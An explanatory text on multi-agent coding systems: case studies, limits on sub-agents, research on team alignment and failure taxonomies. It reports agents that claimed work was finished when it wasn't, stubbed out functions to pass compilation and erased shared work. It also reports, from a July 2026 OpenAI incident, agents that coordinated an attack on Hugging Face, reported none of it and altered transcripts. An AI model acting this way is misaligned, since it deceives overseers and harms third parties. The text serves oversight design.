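To claim a task, an agent put a small text file named after the task into a shared folder. The other agents could see from this *task lock* that someone was already working on, for example, "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim and the second agent had to choose something else. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent the result back and deleted the lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents generally resolved them.

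Locks stop two agents from picking the same task, but there also have to be enough tasks for all the agents. At first, there were hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could work on a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

The agents then got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Because a kernel either starts or doesn't, there was only one task to work on. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, and each one fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

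Carlini made the job divisible again by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a trusted reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its selection correctly. If it didn't, the fault was somewhere in that selection, and the agent could return some of those files to GCC and try again. Returning half the remaining files each time narrows 64 files down to one in six more attempts. The agents could now find different bugs in different files and fix them in parallel. Some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler compiled both, and finding those pairs took a further search.

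Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He kept test output to a few lines because long output would fill an agent's context. He also added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could tell whether it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests that every change had to pass.

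The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but Carlini reports several limits. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs that turn the compiler's output into an executable were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's instead. The compiler fails on some projects, and even at its best setting, the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's at its worst. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, partly because fixes kept breaking something else.

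Lattner (2026), who has spent much of his career on compilers, reviewed the code within two weeks in *The Claude C Compiler*. In the passages that Willison quotes, he compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He also thought several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than building something general. Agents that choose their next task from a list of failing tests might well produce such a design.

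### Hundreds of agents and a web browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, tried a much larger group. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a new web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* how the company arrived at its method after most of its earlier attempts failed.

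Cursor began with equal agents that coordinated through one shared file, where each noted what it was doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait their turn. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Carlini's locks probably worked better because each covered only one task, so an agent that found a task locked could immediately take another.

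Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. Later, the company put a single agent in charge of planning, assigning work, reviewing and merging, which was too much for one agent. It stopped launching new agents, did the work itself and reported that it was done when it wasn't.

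In the final design, a planner breaks the project into tasks and writes no code. If an area is too big, the planner starts another planner for it, which can do the same again. Workers each take one task, work in their own copy of the code and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a note that includes any concerns, surprises and departures from the plan. Yan found that his managers had no way to pass on discoveries. Here, the planner can at least use them to change the tasks it hands out next.

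Lin also found it better not to check everything before merging. When every change had to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and recommends a separate clean-up before any release. Cursor had also tried having one agent check and merge all the work, but it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers.

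The instructions caused as much trouble as the coordination. Agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent their time on obscure features that hardly any website uses. They generated only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks", but a lot when asked for "20–100 tasks". Lin got better results from firm limits such as "no partial implementations" than from reminders to finish the work. He also blames the original specification for an early version of the browser whose architecture could not grow into a full browser. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, and neither post gives its score on a standard set of browser tests, so it is hard to say how good it is.

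### Rewriting Bun

The most thoroughly checked of the three projects is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler can catch many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

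Sumner wanted a close, file-by-file translation that kept the code's behavior the same, which left the agents fewer decisions to make. He made many of the remaining decisions beforehand. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two reviewers with a clean context looked for faults, and a fourth agent applied the corrections.

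About two minutes into the full run, some agents began running Git commands that put aside or erased everyone's unfinished work, because all the agents shared one copy of the code. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner banned all Git commands except those that saved a specific file, and later split 64 agents across four copies, with 16 on each.

At first, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the translated code, and these became the task list. The harness ran the compiler once, sorted the errors by section and file, and divided them among the agents. Sumner had asked for all the sections to compile, but some agents achieved this by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. His instruction had the same weakness as "make sure the tests pass" in the bad login brief. The agents had also started writing long comments to justify their workarounds, so he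 told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Bun's existing tests, which contained more than a million checks, were the final test of the new version. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed all of them on every platform, and Sumner merged it. Bun puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Willison later found traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the Rust version is in everyday use.

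The new version still had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. In one, a line that checked for an error also updated a list. The line looked the same in both languages and worked during development, but Rust leaves that check out of the released program, along with any code inside it, so the program stopped updating the list.

### When there is no simple test

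Yan objected to showcases like the compiler and the browser because most software has no such simple test of success. The compiler had one, since the agents could use GCC to find out what almost any C program should do. Sumner's agents had the old program to copy and years of accumulated tests, neither of which exists for someone who asks for a new login page.

The browser is a less clear example, though it also supports his point. Agents could follow the published standards for how a browser should behave exactly, but those standards didn't specify which features people actually use. Yan calls this human taste, and a project is unlikely to come with a test for it.

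However, a clear test doesn't guarantee success. The agents missed the 32-kilobyte limit even though it was very clear. Work with a ready-made test is also not that rare, because companies often replace an old system with a new one that has to do the same thing. In another Cursor experiment, agents moved part of the company's own product from one web framework to another. They took more than three weeks, adding about 266,000 lines and deleting about 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks, although Lin says it still needs careful review.

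Many jobs combine behavior that tests can check with decisions that a person has to make. On the login page, tests can check whether an empty password is accepted and whether the account locks after five attempts, and separate agents can safely work on those parts once they know which names to use in the code. The shop's owner has to decide whether five attempts is too strict for elderly customers, preferably before any agent writes the rule into the code.

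## Limiting what spawned agents may do

In the login example, one orchestrator started a few agents, and none of them started any others. Many coding products now let sub-agents start their own agents, so before a run begins, somebody has to decide how many agents may run, how many levels deep they may go, how much they may spend, which permissions they get, whom they may message, what stops them, and which person is responsible for the result.

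### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose each agent may start four others. The orchestrator starts 4 sub-agents, these start 16, and those start 64, which makes 84 sub-agents on three levels. If every agent starts *b* others and there are *d* levels, the total is

*b* + *b*<sup>2</sup> + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> = *b*(*b*<sup>*d*</sup> − 1)/(*b* − 1)

Allowing a fifth sub-agent per agent raises the maximum total from 84 to 155, while allowing a fourth level instead raises it to 340. Few jobs divide naturally into that many parts, so a real run would rarely reach either maximum. But a vague instruction such as "check everything thoroughly" gives every agent a reason to start more sub-agents.

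A spending cap has to cover the whole run. A cap on each agent doesn't help much, because the total allowed grows with every agent spawned. If each agent may spend $1, the orchestrator and its 84 sub-agents may spend $85 together.

### What current products allow

The table compares the default limits in three products. The figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026. Those for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come from OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026. Those for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run themselves, come from its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

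| Default limit | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of sub-agents | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Agents at once | 20 sub-agents per session | 6 open threads | 5 active sub-agents per agent |

Codex has the strictest defaults. It starts sub-agents only when the user asks, and those sub-agents can't start their own. OpenAI warns that a higher depth limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents. At the other extreme, OpenClaw would reach 3,905 sub-agents if each agent had five active sub-agents and this continued for five levels, although its separate limits on running agents should keep them from all working at once.

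Claude Code enforces its depth limit by taking away the tool that starts sub-agents, so an agent on the bottom level has to do the work itself. When 20 sub-agents are running, any attempt to start another fails. The tree of 84 would probably reach this limit early, because its first two levels contain 20 agents, which by default wait for the agents below them to finish. Anthropic sets no maximum on the total number started in a session, and restarting a finished sub-agent can push the number running above 20.

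By default, there is no spending limit. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, a developer can set a maximum that includes what the sub-agents spend. When spending reaches that maximum, the harness starts no more sub-agents, stops those still running in the background and ends the run with an error. Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a similar feature in an August test release of Codex. It adds up the tokens from all the agents in a session, reminds them of the budget from time to time and stops them when the budget runs out.

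A developer could also tell the orchestrator to start fewer agents. Claude Code does this by adding a line to the instructions for Claude Opus 5, which starts sub-agents more readily than earlier models. Anthropic still recommends setting the limits, because the added line doesn't guarantee that the model will start fewer agents.

### Permissions and messages

Sub-agents in both Claude Code and Codex inherit most of their permissions, so a user who turns off approval requests to save time may also turn them off for sub-agents created later. Codex applies the user's current choices to every new sub-agent, overriding any different defaults in that agent's own settings file. In Claude Code, if the main conversation skips permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, even if their definitions set a stricter mode.

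Permissions granted to a sub-agent can also spread upwards. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks to do something, the user can approve it once or for the rest of the session. Approval for the session also applies to the main conversation, so a user who meant to let one sub-agent change the database would have given the same permission to every agent in the session.

Leaving a tool out is safer. A reviewer whose tool list contains only reading and searching has no editing tool to misuse, whatever mode the session is in. The list should also leave out the tool for starting sub-agents. A reviewer that runs tests is harder to restrict because it needs a command line, and commands can change files too. Claude Code lets developers run a script before each command to check it. In Anthropic's example, an agent is allowed only to read a database, and the script blocks any command containing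 words such as "INSERT" or "DELETE".

The developer must also decide which agents can communicate. In Claude Code, a sub-agent with the messaging tool gets a list of the other named agents in the session. Removing that tool doesn't fully isolate the agent if it can still write to a folder that others read. Carlini's agents, for example, coordinated entirely through shared files.

A sub-agent's report can arrive through the proper channel and still contain a false claim of approval, because the sub-agent may have copied text such as "the user has approved this change" from a web page. Claude Code therefore labels the report as a sub-agent's output, which carries no authority from the user. It also marks certain suspicious patterns, but it doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, so the permission checks still have to stop a harmful action.

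### When a group does what its members would not

Limits on tools and money don't stop a team from producing something harmful with the tools it has. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams behave as well as the individual models in them. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its models. The researchers call behavior "aligned" if it follows the developer's published rules, which for these models are set out in Claude's constitution.

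Each of the 12 tasks had a business goal that conflicted with good conduct. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and its data show that the most profitable borrowers are often poor people who keep extending their loans. One agent wrote a proposal alone, while a team of agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails before one of them wrote the team's proposal. AI graders scored each proposal for business value and ethics.

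The other two tasks involved software, so the researchers could run the result and measure it. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers measured ethics by the share of recommended articles that were false and the share of sepsis cases that the program missed.

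The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format. The paper's April 2026 title said that AI organizations "are" less aligned, but the revised title says only that they "can be".

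Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out how this happened. Agents with a broad role tended to raise ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did the work without raising any. Other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections often didn't reach the final proposal.

A team of agents can refuse bad requests far less often than each member would alone. Suppose five agents each refuse a bad request half the time, independently of each other. If the team carries on whenever at least one member is willing, it stops only when all five refuse, which happens in about 3% of cases.

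A team can also produce a bad result when nobody has a bad plan. In one news run, an agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the ranking code, which scored each article as

0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. If the program was 90% confident in both cases, a completely false article scored 0.97 and a completely true one 0.27. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent whose formula reduced the score of false articles. The paper reports that neither of the team's two agents could see the other's work.

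In this example, the ranking agent may simply have misunderstood what the list was for, since its formula would make sense for a list of articles that a fact-checker should look at first. The failure would then have little to do with ethics and would be the same sort as the one with the price cache. Shen and colleagues themselves note that a lack of ability can cause a failure of alignment.

Refusals explain only part of the gap. A refusal gets a very high ethics score, and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams in the consulting tasks. Leaving out refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points, about 78% of its original size. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. These raters were paid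 online workers, not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so it isn't known how well they would have agreed.

Teams may just have pursued the assigned goal more effectively, which is harder to rule out. The researchers chose tasks in which a better business result tends to mean worse conduct, and their business rubric penalized proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. On the sepsis task, single agents most often used one plain prompt, while teams tried a wider range of methods and found cheaper policies that missed more patients. A single agent that searched as widely might have found them too. The researchers gave single coding agents extra iterations, but that doesn't show they explored as much.

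A rule that applies to the whole job has to be in every sub-agent's brief, and someone has to check the combined result against it. A reviewer alone may not be enough, because reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One approved a plan that promoted misinformation even though the reviewer's own design was more balanced.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

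In July 2026, OpenAI ran a very difficult security test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

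Nobody had designed these agents as a team or assigned them an orchestrator or reviewers, and many of them judged their test impossible. The incident is therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary coding team would misbehave, or whether an appointed reviewer would have reported the attack. It does show that agents can form a group even when they are designed to be separate, and that a developer can't count on one of them to report misbehavior. Both findings matter for designed teams, because their members already have ways to communicate.

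The account is also incomplete. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the outside investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. One of the agents helping them had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that focusing only on securing the test environment was a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives would keep looking for gaps.

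### What a reviewer needs from the system

A reviewer first has to know which agent did what. If four agents working on the login page had access to the rules file, a reviewer can't tell from "the agent changed the rules file" which one did it. Claude Code marks each message from a sub-agent with the call that started it, and in one version of its developer kit, every sub-agent also has an identifier that stays the same if it stops and resumes. When an agent starts, OpenClaw records its role and what it may control. Codex can give agents nicknames such as "Atlas", but OpenAI says these are only for display.

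The reviewer also needs a record that the agents can't alter. Axios reports that in the OpenAI incident, agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. Claude Code saves each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, which makes it easier to find but doesn't necessarily protect it, because an agent with a command line may be able to change files that belong to the user who started it. The harness should therefore write the record and send it somewhere the agents have no permission to write. The record should include each agent's brief, permissions, commands and results, which also help trace a fault to one agent.

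Finally, the reviewer must be able to reach a person. Approval requests partly allow this. Claude Code and Codex both show which sub-agent made the request, and if Codex is running with nobody available to approve an action, the action fails. But a reviewer often needs to report a problem without requesting an action. Claude Code doesn't give sub-agents its tool for asking the user a question, and the orchestrator may summarize a sub-agent's report before the user sees it.

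If the reviewer finds that the login page reveals who has an account, but the orchestrator reports this to the shop's owner as "minor wording issues", the owner will probably merge the change. To prevent this, the harness can attach the reviewer's full report to the pull request and block the merge until a named person has read it. For a run that starts automatically at night, the developer has to choose that person beforehand.

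## Finding out why a run failed and stopping errors from spreading

The record of a long run can contain a hundred steps or more, and the step where something visibly breaks is often not where the trouble began. Suppose the login page passes its tests and goes live. On the first day, a customer logs in and finds her husband's orders among her own, because the two of them share an email address. The record shows these steps:

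| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent reading the account code | Reported that every customer has a different email address, without looking at the customer data |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Copied this into the briefs for A, B and C |
| 3 | A | Misspelled a column name, saw a test fail and corrected it |
| 4 | B | Wrote the login rules |
| 5 | C | Built a page that shows all orders placed under the customer's email address |
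| 6 | Reviewer | Compared the code with the briefs and approved it |

The fault in C's page started with the report in step 1. C did what its brief implied, and A's misspelling, the only obvious mistake, was gone a minute later.

### A catalog of failures

Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in March 2025. Experts read the traces of runs on more than 150 tasks and identified what went wrong in each. An early version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five systems and had 18 kinds of failure in four groups. MAST reduced these to 14 "failure modes" in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

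Three annotators independently labeled 15 traces to test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but the sample was small. The score also doesn't directly measure the reliability of the labels in the larger MAST collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, because a language model labeled those.

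On the login page, some of the most common modes might look like this:

- *Reasoning–action mismatch*, about 13% of the labeled failures. Agent B writes that it will lock an account after five failed attempts, then writes a function that counts the attempts and never locks anything.
- *Disobeying the task specification*, about 12%. The brief forbids new libraries, and agent B adds one to check email addresses.
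- *Step repetition*, which is also frequent. Agent C runs the same failing test four times without changing the code in between.
- *Incorrect verification*, about 9%. The reviewer runs tests that never try an unknown address, then reports that the page doesn't reveal who has an account.
- *Task derailment*, about 7%. Agent C has to build a form and starts redesigning the shop's menu.
- *Failing to ask for clarification*, also about 7%. The brief doesn't say whether the five failed attempts must come in a row, and agent B picks one reading without asking.

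*Maat* (2026), a paper on checking the messages between agents, points out that the percentages changed between revisions of MAST. They therefore give a rough order at best.

The models behind MAST are also old. None in the first version can be newer than March 2025, and agents may have become better at following a brief since then. Incorrect verification still occurs, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running newer models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

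Part of that gap comes from the definition, since an agent that approves its own wrong answer counts as having verified incorrectly, regardless of what else happened. And if half the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B contained the same failure, finding it in a trace doesn't prove that it caused the run to fail.

MAST also fits some teams better than others, because its traces come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that act for different people and keep their information private. According to the paper, step repetition and two other MAST failure modes don't arise there because they require a shared process. New failure modes do arise, such as an agent never learning that another agent can do what it needs.

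*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that MAST fit one failure well and another poorly among agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one pipeline, the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, but the team still committed to a confident estimate. This failure clearly belongs in MAST's checking group. In another case, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which no MAST mode quite describes.

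### Mistakes that a team fails to correct

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied the narrower problem of what goes wrong when agents discuss an answer over multiple rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical and financial questions, ethical judgments and short programs. The agents got 3,543 wrong, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of those that had gone beyond one round.

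Their six categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. One run can fall into several categories. Language models did most of the labeling, so the researchers also had people describe what went wrong in 200 failed runs before showing them the categories. About 98% of the problems these people noticed fit one of the six.

Recovery failures, in which a team had a chance to correct a mistake and didn't, appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less striking than it looks, because a team that discusses a question and ends up wrong has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful runs, which leaves out the programming tasks and adjusts for the mix of the other tasks, is more informative.

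| Problem | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Agreeing too early (part of consensus) | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents reasoned badly just as often in successful runs as in failed ones, and 91% of the successful runs contained at least one error. The failed teams differed mostly in what they did after an error, and above all in whether they kept working from a wrong understanding of the question. In the login page example, this would be like three agents discussing how to store an email address without any of them asking whether it belongs to one person.

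The timing of the errors fits this. Mistakes by individual agents were most common in the first round, and consensus problems increased in the second, when agents had just read each other's answers. After that, discussion often reinforced a wrong answer. An agent that started in the minority with the right answer persuaded the group in 5.8% of debates and was overruled in 13.5%.

Access to evidence helped far more than any change to the team. On questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not reduce failures significantly. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

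Pitre and colleagues report the share of runs in which a problem appears, while MAST reports shares of all labeled failures, so their percentages can't be compared. Pitre and colleagues also ran their agents on older open-weight models, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The largest was GPT-OSS-120B, and all are well behind the best models of 2026. Their study doesn't cover agents that build software together through shared files, so MAST is still more relevant to teams of coding agents. Neither study shows how often the strongest current models fail in these ways.

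### Tracing a fault to one step

To fix the system, a developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and when, as well as what category it falls into. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would have been enough, it picks the mistake whose correction would have helped most.

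In the login run, correcting A's misspelling would change nothing, because A had already corrected it. Correcting either the report in step 1 or C's page would protect the customer. The error in the report comes first, so it is the decisive error.

Language models are poor at finding such steps. Wang and colleagues describe two reasons. One is that models pick the errors that are easiest to see, such as a badly formatted answer or an incomplete search, even though a later step often repairs them. Another agent can repeat a failed search for a document, but if the first agent invents the document's contents, later agents have little reason to look for it, so the invention survives. The other reason is that traces can be long. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, earlier methods identified the right step about 15% of the time in traces of ten steps, where a random guess would be right 10%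 of the time, and almost never in traces of nearly 100.

DCFA tries to do better in four stages. A language model first lists every suspicious step without deciding which one mattered. It then links an earlier step to a later one if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses these links to propose a decisive error. Finally, for each step linked to the proposed error, it predicts how the run would have ended if everything up to that step had been corrected and the rest left unchanged.

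With six models, DCFA improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. If that means percentage points and the starting accuracy was near 15%, DCFA would still choose the wrong step about three times out of four. Its instructions also include the correct final answer, which developers often don't have. The model only predicts how the corrected runs would go, without executing them.

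If the harness saves the state of the project after each step, a developer can correct one step, restart from there and see whether the failure disappears. If a check can recognize a damaged state, the developer can find one bad step among 100 in about seven tests by halving the range of suspect steps each time. Carlini's agents used the same method to find faulty files.

This works only if the damage persists. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so one successful restart may be luck. Checking whether the correction made the difference requires several restarts with it and several without it.

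### The arithmetic of errors

Since it's so hard to find a mistake afterwards, a developer would rather stop it early. The number of parts in a job makes a large difference. If each of *n* parts has a probability *p* of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If eight parts each go wrong independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 34%. If a check catches 80% of the errors in each part and the agents fix everything it catches, the error rate per part falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or 8%. With 20 parts, the same check reduces that chance from 64% to 18%.

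Errors are independent if an error in one part doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Teams of agents break this assumption in at least two ways.

Errors in different parts may share a cause. If all eight agents work from the same brief, and that brief is wrong 5% of the time, the parts will be either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 5%, compared with 34% if each part had an independent 5% chance of error, but each failure ruins the whole job. A reviewer that relies on the same brief will miss the error and accept all eight parts.

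Agents also build on each other's errors, which is called an *error cascade*. Suppose the eight parts form a chain in which each agent accepts the previous agent's errors. The chance of at least one error is still 34%, but the average number of bad parts rises from 0.4 to 1.6. When a run goes wrong, nearly five of the eight parts need redoing on average.

In that chain, a check between the parts helps more than the same check at the end. If it catches 80% of new errors before the next agent starts, the average number of bad parts falls from 1.6 to about 0.35. A final check with the same success rate would spot the problem in 80% of bad runs, but only after the agents had built several parts on it.

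### How a false claim takes over a team

The chain above assumes that agents always accept a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how often they do. Their model resembles those for infectious disease. It follows one false claim and gives each agent *i* a probability *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) of relying on that claim in round *t*. In the next round, the probability is

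*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)) × [1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − *β* *s*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim, which drop it at a rate *δ*. The second covers agents that don't yet rely on it. Each colleague *j* whose messages they read has a chance *β* of passing the claim on if *j* relies on it, and an agent adopts the claim if at least one colleague passes it on. If *β* is 0.37, an agent that reads one mistaken colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round. With three mistaken colleagues, the chance is 1 − 0.63<sup>3</sup>, or 75%.

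The researchers chose the values of *β* and *δ* that best matched the spread they observed:

| Topology | Chance of passing the claim on (*β*) | Rate of dropping it (*δ*) | Agents relying on it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values were estimated from the same curves they fit, so the close fit is not a prediction. The value of *δ* is notably small because agents hardly ever gave up the claim once they had adopted it. Agents in a decentralized team passed it on least readily, but each heard it from so many others that nearly all adopted it anyway.

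Xie and colleagues use the model to derive a warning sign: a claim that few agents hold so far will spread if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *δ*. Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into each other. If four agents all read each other's messages, *ρ* is 3. With the decentralized values, *β* × *ρ* is 1.11, more than 40 times *δ*. The rule gives no warning in a strictly one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero, even though a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. The researchers call the rule a heuristic and advise against using it as a calibrated measure of risk.

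Researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular multi-agent frameworks and tracked how it spread. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. This is an example of *false consensus*, agreement among agents that the evidence does not support.

This result calls for some caution because the notice was in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work, and agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the finished work. The experiment is therefore closest to giving an agent a bad brief, as the orchestrator did in step 2 of the login run.

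How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it began. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with an orchestrator, a false claim that began with the orchestrator reached every agent. One that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's error or pass it to every agent. For example, the sub-agent's mistake about email addresses was harmless until the orchestrator copied it into three briefs.

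Xie and colleagues also argue that corrections take more work the later they are made. On average, an intervention at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. That increase is expected, since bad work has more rounds to accumulate before a later intervention. The figures don't show whether late corrections succeed less often.

Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and inspects every message. It works as follows:

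1. It breaks the message into single claims, such as "every customer has a different email address".
2. It compares each claim with a record of those already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and blocks those that contradict it.
3. A claim that does neither is uncertain. Depending on the setting, the program passes it on with a warning label, verifies it only if it comes from an influential agent such as the orchestrator, or always verifies it.
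4. It returns blocked claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of attempts, it leaves them out so the work can continue.

The researchers tested this with planted claims, some presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table compares its three settings with agents that reread their own work before sending it. Tokens and times are averages per usable, uncontaminated result.

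| Method | Runs with a usable, uncontaminated result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Label uncertain claims | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Verify claims from influential agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Verifying only the influential agents' claims is the cheapest setting and provides most of the benefit. Verifying every claim costs nearly twice as much and adds two percentage points.

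Blocking false claims was essential. In a separate test, the researchers let the program flag false claims but not block them, and only 3.1% of runs stayed uncontaminated, compared with 2.2% without any protection. Flagging alone used almost five times as many tokens and made almost no difference.

It is less clear how well this would work on a new software project. The program checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tests, and nobody has one for the shop's customers. The record of confirmed claims could even make matters worse if it included the false claim that every customer has a different email address, because the program would then block an agent that later discovered that some customers share one.

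### Voting among repeated runs

Systems can also reduce errors by having several agents do the same subtask and keeping the answer that most of them give. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making systems reliable through this redundancy and consensus rather than by improving the individual agents. "Six Sigma" is a manufacturing quality standard, usually stated as no more than 3.4 defects per million.

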